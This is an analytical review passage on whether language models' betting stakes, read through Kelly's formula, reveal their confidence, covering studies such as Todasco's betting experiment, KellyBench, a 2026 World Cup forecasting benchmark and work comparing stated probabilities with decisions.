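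Stakes can also reflect people's beliefs when those beliefs are wrong. Ted Ruffman and colleagues, whose work Persaud describes, asked three-year-olds to predict where a character in a story would go and to bet counters on it. The children tended to bet high on wrong predictions, even though their eyes moved to the right place.

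## Do a model's even-odds stakes show how likely it is to be right?

*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) reports the most direct test with language models. Three models, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, bet on whether six other models had answered 100 questions correctly. The questions were mathematics and logic problems whose answers a program could check, such as whether 443 is prime or what remainder 5^96 leaves when divided by 49. The bettors saw each question but not the answers. They also saw a short description of each of the six models, which gave its approximate size but not its name.

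Each run started with 1,000,000 invented coins and lasted four rounds of 25 questions. For each question, the bettor predicted whether each of the six models had answered correctly, and staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds. This made 150 bets a round, and their stakes couldn't total more than the current bankroll. After each of the first three rounds, the bettor learned the results and its new balance. In the prompt, Todasco called the bettor an expert gambler and told it to maximise its bankroll. Each betting model played three times, giving 5,400 bets from nine runs. Qwen was a late substitute for Kimi K2 Thinking, which kept stalling in the betting runs.

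The three models also made 5,400 predictions without stakes and were right 79.1% of the time, compared with 81.5% with stakes. The p-value is 0.089, so chance could explain the difference. The whole improvement came from predictions about the three models that Todasco classed as older, where accuracy rose from 66.6% to 71.8%.

Accuracy was much more strongly related to the size of the stake. Of the 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, 168 (98.8%) were right, compared with 73.9% of bets of up to 1,000 coins. Todasco concludes that the stakes tracked the models' confidence, but doesn't convert them into probabilities.

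### What Kelly's formula gives

A stake of 40,000 coins is 4% of the opening bankroll, so its Kelly-implied probability is 52%. A stake at the 100,000-coin limit is 10%, which implies 55%, the highest probability any first-round stake can imply. By the final round the average bankroll was 4.3 million coins, and at that average a stake at the limit implies only about 51%.

| Stake in coins | Bets | Right | Kelly-implied probability in round 1 | With 4.3 million coins |
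|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% | 50% to 50.05% | 50% to 50.01% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% | 50.05% to 50.5% | 50.01% to 50.1% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% | 50.5% to 52% | 50.1% to 50.5% |
| 40,000 to 100,000 | 170 | 98.8% | 52% to 55% | 50.5% to 51.2% |

The order is right, but anyone who took these probabilities literally would think that the models were close to guessing on every bet.

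The limit on single stakes is one reason, and the shared bankroll is another. With 150 bets to cover, a model that spends everything in the first round stakes 6,667 coins on average, which gives an average reading of 50.3%. As in the earlier example with ten questions, a log bettor facing this many favourable bets would spend nearly its whole bankroll whether its credences were around 0.6 or around 0.9. In three of the nine runs, the stakes added up to about 0.2% more than the bankroll, so those models were evidently sizing their stakes to use the whole bankroll.

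The instruction to maximise the balance also affects what the stakes show. A model that took it to mean the highest expected number of coins would bet as much as possible on its safest predictions and the minimum on all the others. In the first round, that means nine stakes of 100,000 coins, one of 99,860, and 140 of a single coin. Many of those one-coin bets could be on predictions the model thought were 90% likely to be right. A Kelly bettor would spread its coins over more of the near-certain predictions, but it too would have little reason to use a limited budget on doubtful ones. So a small stake in this game may mean only that the model had safer predictions to bet on, which would help explain why the predictions with the smallest stakes were still right about three times in four.

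The models followed such a plan only loosely, if at all. With the bankrolls they had, it would have produced about 850 stakes at or near the limit over the nine runs, but they made 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, and most of their bets were mid-sized.

Qwen's second run is the most extreme case. It staked one coin on every prediction in the first round, got 105 of the 150 right, and earned 60 coins. Kelly's formula converts each of those stakes to a probability of 50.00005%. Neither the limit nor the budget prevented larger bets. The model may have decided to watch first and bet later, since only the final balance counted and it would see all the results whatever it staked. A Kelly bettor has no reason to wait, because it can ignore later bets. The run still finished with 6.3 million coins, fifth out of nine. We don't know the model's credences in the first round and can't infer them from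 its stakes.

### Larger stakes in later rounds

The hit rates in the table combine bets from all four rounds, and both accuracy and bankrolls rose as the game went on.

| Round | Average bankroll at the start | Stake if divided evenly over 150 bets | Predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 6,667 | 75.3% |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 10,000 | 79.1% |
| 3 | 2.6 million | 17,300 | 84.4% |
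| 4 | 4.3 million | 28,700 | 87.2% |

Suppose a bettor with these bankrolls and this accuracy divided its coins evenly in every round, regardless of the questions. Its bets in the first two rounds would all be 10,000 coins or less, and about 77% of them would be right. Its bets in the last two rounds would all be larger, and about 86% of them would be right. The real figures for the two middle rows of the earlier table are 76.0% and 89.1%. Growing bankrolls could therefore account for well over half of the difference between those rows, even if the models were equally confident in every bet within a round.

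Among the smaller bets, accuracy hardly varies with size once the one-coin round is excluded. That round supplied 150 of the 871 smallest bets. Without it, bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for bets of 1,001 to 10,000.

Dividing each stake by the bankroll, as Kelly's formula requires, removes the effect of growing wealth but would also hide the improvement in accuracy. An even split of the bankroll gives an implied probability of 50.3% in every round, even though the share of correct predictions rises from 75% to 87%.

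The largest bets were right 98.8% of the time. Random staking within each round wouldn't explain this, because no betting run got more than 89.3% of its predictions right in any round.

The bankroll figures also contain evidence that some stakes were informative within a single round. Suppose a model stakes its whole bankroll in a round, and a share w of those coins is on predictions that turn out right. Its bankroll grows by the fraction g = 2w - 1. If it holds some coins back, w has to be higher to produce the same growth. So

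w ≥ (1 + g)/2.

In the first round of its first run, Qwen turned 1.0 million coins into about 2.0 million. Allowing for rounding, at least 97% of the coins it staked were on correct predictions, although only 77% of its predictions were correct. In the second round of its second run, it turned 1.0 million coins into about 1.9 million, with at least 92% of its staked coins on correct predictions and 75% of its predictions correct. Qwen clearly put more coins on better bets. Todasco describes it as the model that behaved most like a Kelly bettor.

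The evidence for Grok is weaker. In its first run, Grok got 77% of its first-round predictions right and finished the round with 1.5 million coins. Equal stakes on all 150 predictions would have earned about the same.

### Knowing which models are good

The six models' results were very unequal, so a bettor in this game could do well by working out which models were reliable, without judging individual questions.

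| Model that answered | Right on yes-or-no questions | Right on numerical questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 91% | 100% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 98.5% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R2 | 88% | 98.5% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 92% | 90% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 44% | 35% | 38% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 47% | 9% | 22% |

The descriptions made the weak models easy to spot. They listed 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) for Gemma, about 7 billion for Haiku, and at least 67 billion for each of the other four.

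A bettor that always predicted success for the top four and failure for the bottom two would get 517 of the 600 predictions right, or 86%. None of Todasco's 18 runs, with or without stakes, did as well over the full 100 questions. Three of the betting runs, two by Mistral and one by Qwen, seem to have adopted this rule after the first round. All three scored 80.0%, 88.0% and 89.3% in the last three rounds, as they would if they had stopped varying their predictions from question to question.

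If those scores are the rule's own, it would have got 87% in the first round as well. In that case, the second round had more questions on which the rule failed, and part of the later rise in accuracy came from the mix of questions. The models' improvement on the first round would come mainly from learning to bet against Haiku and Gemma.

Suppose this bettor stakes 20,000 coins on each of the top four models and 5,000 against each of the bottom two. Its larger bets are right 94% of the time and its smaller ones 70%. If it saves its largest stakes for the two DeepSeek models and Gemini on numerical questions, it wins 196 of those 198 bets (99.0%), almost exactly the hit rate of Todasco's largest bets. The only information it uses about a question is whether the answer is a number.

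Such stakes can still reflect confidence. A model that has good reason to trust Gemini more than Gemma should have higher credences in Gemini's answers and stake more on them, which is useful for choosing between the two. But someone deciding which of Gemini's answers to check needs the stakes to be lower on the questions Gemini gets wrong. The combined hit rates could look just as good even if the stakes were no lower on those questions.

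The figure of 168 out of 170 is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the 5,400 bets were about only 600 different answers. Each answer came up once in each of the nine runs, so the 170 largest bets might concern as few as 19 answers. If several of those bets were on the same easy answer, their successes are close to one success counted several times.

### How to separate these explanations

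Comparing bets made with the same bankroll, in the same round and on the same model would settle this. Each run has 25 such bets per round for each of the six models. For each group of 25, one could compare the hit rate of the twelve largest stakes with that of the twelve smallest, then average the differences over all groups. If the larger stakes did better, stake size contained information about individual questions. Otherwise, it showed only when the bettor placed the bet and which model the bet was about. Repeating the comparison separately for yes-or-no and numerical questions would show whether the bettor noticed anything beyond the type of question.

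Todasco's published tables give hit rates by stake, by round and by group of models, but not by all three together. The betting logs contain enough information to calculate that breakdown, since each entry lists the round, the question, the model that answered, the prediction and the stake. Todasco has posted the data and analysis code on the Open Science Framework, a public archive, as project dc24t.

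Even with complete logs, the result might be imprecise. The top four models made only 23 mistakes in 400 answers, so there are few chances to see whether stakes were lower when these models were wrong. Most of the evidence would have to come from bets on Haiku and Gemma. The analysis would also have to treat the nine bets on each answer as related, for example by resampling whole answers rather than single bets.

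A new experiment could avoid most of these problems by giving the model a fresh bankroll for every question, asking about one answer at a time, and using questions that the answering model gets right about half the time. Fresh bankrolls would bring back the outside-wealth problem described earlier, but they would stop later stakes from being larger merely because the model had become richer.

### Confidence ratings under another name

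*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) also reports "bets" by language models, but these aren't stakes. Models debated each other and, after each of three speeches, privately estimated their own chance of winning on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt encouraged them to think of this number as a dollar amount, which was meant to make them choose more carefully. The method describes no bankroll or payout, and debaters lost no dollars when they lost a debate.

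The models' average confidence rose from 72.9 to 83.3 over the debate. Since only one side can win, two debaters with sensible estimates should average about 50, so the study is good evidence that the models were overconfident. The study didn't measure how they would size a bet. If a researcher mistook the opening average for a stake of 72.9 dollars out of 100, Kelly's formula would convert it to a probability of 86% instead of the 73% the models had stated.

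Because the ratings were private, a debater could not use them to impress its opponent, as it could with an announced bet. Bluffing is therefore an unlikely reason for the high ratings.

### Bets on a model's own answers

Todasco's models judged other models' answers, and a model may behave differently when it bets on its own answers. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six openly available models a question with a possible answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the conversation either as the model's own reply or as something the user had written. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. If stakes rise with confidence at all, a scale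 based on bets about other models' answers would probably overstate how likely a model is to be right when it bets on its own.

No replication of Todasco's experiment seems to have appeared. The nearest later test at even odds is by Wang (2026), in *MIRROR*, a benchmark of how well models know their own abilities. Sixteen models answered questions from eight fields and bet from 1 to 10 points on each answer. They gained the points if the answer was right and lost them if it was wrong. (The benchmark's documentation at one place describes the bet as a choice between high and low, but the prompt asks for a number from 1 to 10.)

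The Kelly-implied probability isn't defined here because the models had no bankroll to divide the stake by. A model maximizes its expected points by betting 10 whenever it gives its answer a better than even chance of being right, and 1 otherwise. Wang acknowledges that this way of awarding points isn't a proper scoring rule.

To measure calibration, Wang divides each bet by 10 and treats the result as a probability, so a bet of 7 counts as 70%. The average gap between these probabilities and the share of correct answers was 8 percentage points for the best model and 53 for the worst. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong), so lower is better. With these probabilities, the models averaged 0.315, which is worse than the 0.25 that a forecaster with no information about the answers would score by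 saying 50% every time.

Part of that failure may come from how Wang converts bets to probabilities. Wang's scale treats a bet of 5 as 50% confidence, but a Kelly bettor whose whole bankroll was ten points would bet 5 when 75% confident. A model that maximized its expected points would bet all 10 on an answer it thought was 60% likely to be right, and Wang's scale would record that as 100%. The poor scores show that a tenth of the bet is a bad estimate of how often the model is right, but they can't show whether the model was right more often when it bet more.

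Wang also gave the models feedback on how they had done in one field, then compared their bets in that field with their bets in an unrelated one. For most models, the difference was close to zero. Todasco's models did change their predictions after seeing results, but they had a table of other models' successes and failures, and two of those other models failed most of the time.

In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), a separately trained network sets the wagers instead of the language models, and the payouts aren't at even odds. The paper therefore doesn't test whether a model's even-odds stakes show how likely it is to be right.

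A study of confidence without bets suggests that stakes may mostly separate easy questions from the rest. In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran (2026) collected yes-or-no judgements of confidence from 20 leading models on six benchmarks. The judgements were related to performance, but the relation collapsed once Moran removed the questions on which all the models agreed. When models differed in confidence, the more confident model was hardly more likely to be right. If stakes work the same way, most models would bet heavily on the same easy questions, and a large stake would be better evidence about the question than about the model that placed it.

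## Do models bet in line with the probabilities they state?

A researcher can't separate a language model's credence from its attitude to risk using stakes and outcomes alone, but can also ask the model for a probability and compare the answer with its bet. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues did this with seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025).

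They began with a case where the right probability is obvious. A market puts the chance that a fair coin lands heads at 0.25 (0.75 in a second version), and the model has $100 to bet with. The prompt told the model to maximise logarithmic utility, named the Kelly criterion and gave worked examples. A Kelly bettor who knows that the coin is fair stakes (0.5 - 0.25)/(1 - 0.25), or a third of its money, on the underpriced side. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash staked that amount in both versions. GPT-4o mini missed by $8 and $21, and Mistral Small by $17 and $18. Gemma 2 9B, one of the two smallest models, bet on the wrong side in one version. (One of the worked examples was wrong. It recommended $13.30 for a bet where Kelly's formula gives $40, which may have misled some of the weaker models.)

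Several models could do the arithmetic when they knew the probability. The main test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Pal and colleagues asked each model to state its probability as a number. They got a second estimate by asking for a one-letter answer, T or F, and measuring how much probability the model gave to each letter. In a separate prompt, they presented the Metaculus forecast as a market price and asked the model to bet from a capital of $100.

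The models' bets matched their stated probabilities poorly. For most models, the average bet was further from the Kelly stake than a bet of zero would have been. No model picked the profitable side, judged by its own probability, more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models picked the other side in most cases.

### Could the market price explain the gap?

The models stated their probabilities without seeing the market price, then bet after seeing it. A sensible forecaster would take the price into account, so a model's probability might have changed by the time it bet.

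This can't explain a bet that is further from the original Kelly stake than zero is. A model that moves part of the way to the price shrinks its stake by a fixed share but never changes its side, like the fractional Kelly bettors described earlier, so its new stake is always closer to the original than zero is. A bet can be further away than zero only if it is on the wrong side or more than twice the right size.

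A model that fully accepted the price would have no reason to prefer either side. The prompt required a bet, so such a model might choose at random and would then be on the wrong side about half the time. This could explain much of the mismatch, but not the results of models that were on the wrong side more than half the time.

A different mistake would fit better. A model might bet on the outcome it rates as more likely, when it should bet on the one that is underpriced by its own estimate. If its stated probability of Yes is 0.70 and the market price of Yes is 0.85, Kelly's formula gives a stake of 18% of its money on No, even though the model rates Yes as more likely. A model making this mistake would bet on Yes. It would be on the wrong side whenever its probability is less extreme than the market's, which could easily be half the time or more.

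Another problem with the one-letter answers is that they gave the model no room to reason, while the betting prompt set no limit on reasoning. If a model leans heavily towards T before reasoning and decides on No afterwards, the mismatch shows that its answer changed. Across all the experiments in the study, probabilities taken from the letters were also much worse calibrated than stated ones, with an average error of 43 percentage points against 13.

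Pal and colleagues found that a model's calibration was a weak predictor of how consistently it bet. But they tested only seven models, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. None of their correlations for betting exceeded 0.64. The models are also old, with the newest dating from 2025.

### Stakes at the 2026 World Cup

In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) tested newer models and asked for the probabilities and the bet in the same reply. Before each of the 104 matches, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok searched the web for news. Each then gave probabilities for a win by either team or a draw, picked an outcome and staked between 0 and 100 virtual dollars on it. Bets paid out at real bookmakers' odds. The models could look up the odds before giving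 their probabilities and bets, so they could take the odds into account in both.

The models made nearly the same forecasts, but their stakes differed much more. They agreed on the most likely outcome in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for a win by the first-named team had a correlation of 0.97 to 0.99 with the market's.

| Model | Bets | Average stake | Correlation of stake with confidence | Bets against the market favourite | Return on money staked |
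|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | $21 | -0.20 | 58% | -18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | $27 | 0.53 | 36% | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 103 | $84 | 0.54 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok | 104 | $61 | 0.85 | 5% | +10.3% |

Ding and colleagues call Grok's betting Kelly-like because its stakes followed its confidence so closely, but at these odds the Kelly stake depends on how far the bettor's probability p exceeds the price m. The formula is (p - m)/(1 - m), so a bettor that thinks a favourite is correctly priced should stake nothing on it.

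The correlation between Grok's stakes and its claimed edge, meaning its probability minus the market's, was 0.13. In a linear fit, edge would explain less than 2% of the variation in its stakes, while confidence would explain 72%. Grok was mostly putting its money on the teams it expected to win, whereas Kelly's standard also takes the market's odds into account. Claude's negative correlation looks worse but could be closer to Kelly, because Claude staked more on outsiders that it considered underpriced. Its losses show that its view of those outsiders was wrong, but not whether its stakes matched that view.

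The 0.13 probably understates how much Grok responded to its edge. The model's probabilities nearly equalled the market's, so the edge is a small difference, and a small error in either number can be larger than the edge itself. Ding and colleagues mostly used one bookmaker's opening odds, and the models may have found different ones. Before calculating the edge, Ding and colleagues also removed the bookmaker's margin of about 5%, which a bettor has to pay. Even a perfect Kelly bettor's stakes wouldn't be exactly proportional to the edge, because the Kelly formula divides the edge by 1 - m, where m is the market price, and this makes stakes larger on favourites. With an edge of five percentage points, the Kelly stake is 25% at a price of 0.80 and 6% at a price of 0.20.

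At even odds, a higher credence always means a larger edge, so a model that bets more when it is more confident would still put its bets in the right order of size.

### What the World Cup stakes imply

Ding and colleagues print one bet in detail. One of the models gave Brazil a 55% chance of beating Norway and staked $40 on Brazil. If its bankroll was the $100 on offer, this is the Kelly stake only at a price of 0.25, or odds of 3 to 1. But Brazil was the favourite, and the favourite among three outcomes must cost at least a third. At that price, the stake implies a probability of 60%, and at a price of 0.50 it implies 70%. So at any plausible odds the stake was too large for the stated probability. (Norway won 2-1.)

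A limit that holds at any price makes it possible to check the averages too. The Kelly-implied probability can be written as

m + f(1 - m) = f + m(1 - f),

so it is never lower than the stake fraction f. Gemini's average stake of $84 therefore implies an average probability of at least 84%. Gemini's likeliest outcomes came true 65% of the time, and Ding and colleagues found that all four models gave their likeliest outcomes lower probabilities than their success rates justified. Gemini's stated probabilities must then have averaged less than about 65%. Grok nearly always backed the favourite, so its average stake of $61 implies more than 70%, while its stated probabilities must have averaged less than 68%.

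Caution can't explain these gaps, because a cautious bettor stakes less than the Kelly amount. Outside wealth might explain them, because each match came with a new $100 and a model could have counted all 104 sums as its own money. That would make Gemini's stakes reasonable if its picks were underpriced, but it bet on 103 of the 104 matches, and a forecaster whose probabilities are that close to the market's should rarely find a bet worth making after a 5% margin.

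Ding and colleagues have released the odds and the models' full replies, so anyone can repeat the calculation for each of the 335 bets. This would show whether any model's stakes follow (p - m)/(1 - m) when m is the correct price, and whether Claude's follow it more closely than Grok's.

### When a program chooses the stake

In *KellyBench*, models had much more time and better tools. Five models each bet on the 2023-24 English Premier League season five times, with instructions to grow their bankroll as much as possible. They could analyse decades of match data and write programs to forecast results. Every model lost money on average.

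Nearly all of the models discussed Kelly's rule in their reasoning, but many didn't follow it. In 9 of the 25 runs, the model used no principled way of sizing its bets when it placed them. In 7, it had written code for Kelly stakes but didn't run it when placing bets. GPT-5.4 discussed the rule at length and then staked simple percentages of its bankroll, mostly between 4% and 8%. An observer who applied Kelly's formula to a flat 8% stake at even odds would infer a credence of 54% for every bet, whatever the model thought of the match.

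One Gemini 3.1 Pro run calculated its stakes from a fixed bankroll of £200 written into its code, although its real bankroll had changed. One Claude Opus 4.6 run cut its Kelly fraction from 0.25 to 0.15 after a series of losses. If its program gave a team a 60% chance at even odds, its stake would have fallen from 5% to 3% of its bankroll, and an observer who still assumed quarter Kelly would think the forecast had dropped to 56%.

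Kimi K2.5 placed the most extreme stake by accident. It had trouble writing commands in the right format, and one garbled command staked 98% of its bankroll on a match between Burnley and Luton. The Kelly-implied probability is never below the fraction of the bankroll staked, so this bet implies a probability of at least 98% at any odds.

One GPT-5.4 run compared its forecasts with the bookmakers' odds and concluded that it couldn't beat them. It bet one penny on most matchdays because the rules required at least one bet. Kelly's formula converts those stakes to probabilities almost equal to those implied by the odds, which fits the model's conclusion.

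When a model uses its staking code, an observer who knows the staking rule can very accurately infer the model's probability from the size of its bet. *KellyBench* prints the output of Claude Opus 4.6's program for the season's opening match, Burnley against Manchester City. The model had £220, and the program staked a quarter of the Kelly amount.

| Bet | Stake | Probability implied by the odds | Reading as full Kelly | Reading as quarter Kelly | Program's forecast |
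|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley to win | £17 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 39.5% | 40.1% |
| Draw | £6 | 18.2% | 20.4% | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| Two goals or fewer | £5 | 45.5% | 46.7% | 50.4% | 49.5% |

The quarter-Kelly readings are within a percentage point of the forecasts, and most of the remaining difference comes from rounding the stakes. But the forecasts came from a statistical program trained on old results, which gave a newly promoted team a 40% chance against the champions. In one of its runs, Claude considered the apparent edge on a Burnley match implausible but followed the program anyway. It had little choice, because its instructions said that any agent that bet on intuition would be banned. Before the same opening match, GPT-5.4 wrote that it remembered the real score, a 3-0 win for Manchester City, but it also set that knowledge aside. In both cases, the stake would not show what the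 language model thought.

The prediction-market agent in *Beyond Forecasting* deliberately separates forecasting from betting by having code set its quarter-Kelly stakes. Working backwards from a stake therefore only recovers the forecast that went into the code, which would be easier to look up in the agent's records. The match between stake and forecast also isn't evidence that a language model bets consistently, because the model didn't choose the stake. In one configuration, the agent mixes the model's forecast with the market price, so the stake doesn't reflect the model's forecast alone.

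A missing bet is harder to interpret. The agent may have skipped a market because the data was out of date, too few people were trading, or four other bets ranked higher.

*Beyond Forecasting* also replayed the same archive of forecasts under five trading rules, so all the differences between the stakes came from the rules. Stakes proportional to the edge lost 55.5% of the money staked, while the full system of filters and quarter-Kelly stakes gained 15.9%.

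### Could a rational agent believe the stated probabilities?

Comparing a model's bet with the Kelly stake tests both whether the model bets on its stated probability and whether it has logarithmic utility. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested models without assuming logarithmic utility. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They checked for patterns of decisions that no rational agent with those probabilities could produce, whatever value it placed on the outcomes. The tests also allow for agents that weight probabilities in a distorted way.

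The main test works because a rational agent can base its decisions only on what it believes. Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 30% chance of heart disease. If 30% is everything the model knows about whether they are ill, its decisions about them shouldn't depend on which of them really are. If it diagnoses the sick ones more often, its decisions draw on information that the 30% leaves out.

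Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four medical tasks with DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two versions of GPT-5, one set to reason at length and the other very little. All 16 combinations of model and task failed, but by widely varying amounts. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of the model's decision by 23% in the worst case and not at all in a few others. In 12 of the 16 combinations, some improvement remained after the researchers accounted for the patient's recorded details.

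A model can fail the test without hiding information. When Yamin and colleagues asked for the same probability repeatedly, the answers typically varied by about 10 percentage points. If a model bases its decision on one such estimate and states another, the decision will contain information about the patient that the stated probability lacks, even if the model reports honestly both times.

The other results were more favourable. A rational agent should become more willing to diagnose a disease as its probability rises. When the choice was between diagnosing the disease and ruling it out, every combination met this condition except Llama 4 Scout on diabetes. Most of the other violations involved the option to defer, and GPT-5 with long reasoning had no violations.

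Yamin and colleagues also told the models that their probabilities would be scored by either squared error or absolute error. Under absolute error, as explained earlier, an agent that cared only about its score would report 0 or 1. GPT-5 with long reasoning changed its answers by about 7 points on average, less than they varied anyway, so it evidently wasn't adjusting them to improve its score. Llama 4 Scout changed its answers by about 22 points on average.

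### Answers that models should have withheld

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, studied a choice that is closer to a bet. A model could answer a question or abstain. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one cost λ points and abstaining earned nothing. With confidence c, answering is worth it on average if c - λ(1 - c) is positive, which means

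c > λ/(1 + λ).

If a wrong answer loses 10 points, a model should answer only when it is at least 91% confident, and at 100 points, only when it is at least 99% confident. When Wang and colleagues raised the penalty step by step, the models still answered almost every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

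On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%. With penalties of 10 or more, its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. On a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty, it scored -0.69, but it would have scored almost zero if it had followed its stated confidence. All ten models in this comparison would have scored higher by following their stated confidence.

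The models may have given these answers, most of them wrong, because they have a strong habit of answering questions and imaginary points don't overcome it. That explanation is simpler than treating the answers as bets, which would imply that the models were nearly certain of them. The habit might matter less when a model has already answered and only has to choose a stake.

### Stronger models are more consistent

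Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, provide the best evidence on recent models. They gave nine models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. The cases concerned whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was a werewolf, or which way a social science experiment had turned out. The models estimated how likely the event was in three questions and made decisions in the other 13. Four of those 13 were bets that won 2, 4, 9 or 19 points if the event was true and lost one point otherwise. The experimenters chose these point values without regard to the case, so the models could not infer anything about the answer from them, as they could from the prices in Pal and colleagues' study.

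Smolin and Wilder assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For a decision such as accepting a bet, they fit the formula

log-odds of accepting = a + b × log-odds of z,

with b positive, so that a higher z always makes acceptance more likely. The model accepts half the time when the log-odds of z equal -a/b, which gives the threshold at which it becomes willing to bet. Each answer can vary at random around what z predicts, so two conflicting answers don't by themselves count against the model.

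To test the assumption, the researchers estimated z from the stated probabilities alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

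At odds of 2 to 1, someone who cares only about average points should accept a bet at any probability above one third. Weaker models often demanded a higher probability when a choice was presented as a bet than when it was presented as a rule or a cost. Smolin and Wilder note that this could be risk aversion. For example, a model that counted losses double would need a probability of one half. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested, showed almost no such difference.

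Smolin and Wilder also repeated the main test of Yamin and colleagues, using z in place of a single stated probability. The strongest models' decisions then contained little information about the truth beyond what z already provided. This supports the idea that random variation between answers, rather than hidden knowledge, caused much of the earlier failure.

### Which output shows the belief?

When a model's bet and its statement disagree, a natural view in the tradition of Ramsey and de Finetti is that the bet shows what the model really believes, because a speaker risks nothing by making a statement. Pal and colleagues found some support for this. When they told models to maximise expected money and then logarithmic utility, the models picked the same side about 90% of the time, so something stable must have determined their choices. But a habit of backing favourites would be just as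 stable as a belief. A model also risks nothing by betting, since the dollars are imaginary.

There is better evidence for trusting the models' stated probabilities than their bets. At the World Cup, the four models' probabilities were nearly as accurate as the market's, with Brier scores of 0.471 to 0.483 against 0.469, while the returns on their stakes ranged from -18% to +10%. In the study of abstention, the models would have made better decisions if they had acted on their stated confidence. These results show that the statements contain useful information, though not necessarily that they are what the models believe.

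A model's stated probabilities can also contradict each other. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) looked for contradictions that would let someone bet against the model and profit whatever happened. GPT-OSS-120B answered 14 related questions about share prices on each of 100 occasions. The guaranteed profit averaged 0.2% of the money staked and reached 1% on six occasions. A perfectly rational agent couldn't hold all those probabilities at once, but contradictions this small wouldn't much affect how to interpret a single probability.

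Perhaps the model has no single belief that either its stated probability or its bet could show. Pal and colleagues take this possibility seriously, as well as the simpler one that their ways of asking for a probability were poor. The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein have argued that something inside a model counts as a belief only if it meets several standards, including that the model uses it to decide what to do. By that standard, a probability that a model states but doesn't use in its decisions isn't a belief, even if it is accurate.

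Some experiments with smaller models fit this view. In *Instrumenting Failure* (2026), models played card and board games with hidden information and stated their beliefs about what they couldn't see. Qwen's and Mistral's moves fitted their stated beliefs somewhat better than chance, but OLMo's didn't. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimated a model's beliefs from its internal activity, instead of relying on its statements, as it moved through a simple maze. The model's moves fitted those estimates better after it had reasoned than before. In three examples, it correctly reported that the way was blocked but moved into the wall anyway.

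Reasoning can also change the belief itself. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers. A bet and a stated probability from separate conversations may therefore disagree because the model reached different conclusions, and both may have been sincere. To compare them, a researcher should ask for both after the same reasoning, or ask for each many times and average the answers.

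If we assume that the strongest recent models hold a single belief about how likely an event is, we can predict reasonably well both what they say and which bets they accept. Asking for a probability is a good way to measure that belief. But Smolin and Wilder only let models accept or decline bets of a fixed size. When models chose their own stakes at the World Cup, even those with nearly identical forecasts bet very different amounts.

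## What changes a model's stakes when the odds stay the same?

A single model's stakes can vary even when the odds, and what it knows about them, stay the same. A change of belief can't explain this variation, but anyone who applies Kelly's formula will interpret it as one.

A slot machine is a good test because the chance of winning is the same on every spin. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 each and a machine that paid three times the stake 30% of the time, for an average loss of 10 cents per dollar staked. Before each spin, the model could bet or stop for good. Every bet was $10 in half the games, and in the other half the model chose a stake from $5 to $100. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B, are weak by 2026 standards.

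A bet at 2 to 1 breaks even when the chance of winning is one third, so the Kelly stake on this machine is zero. For any positive stake, Kelly's formula gives

p = (1 + 2f)/3,

which is always more than a third. Half of the prompts stated the 30% win rate. Taken literally, a $10 bet from $100 in one of those games means that the model put its chance at 40% just after reading that it was 30%.

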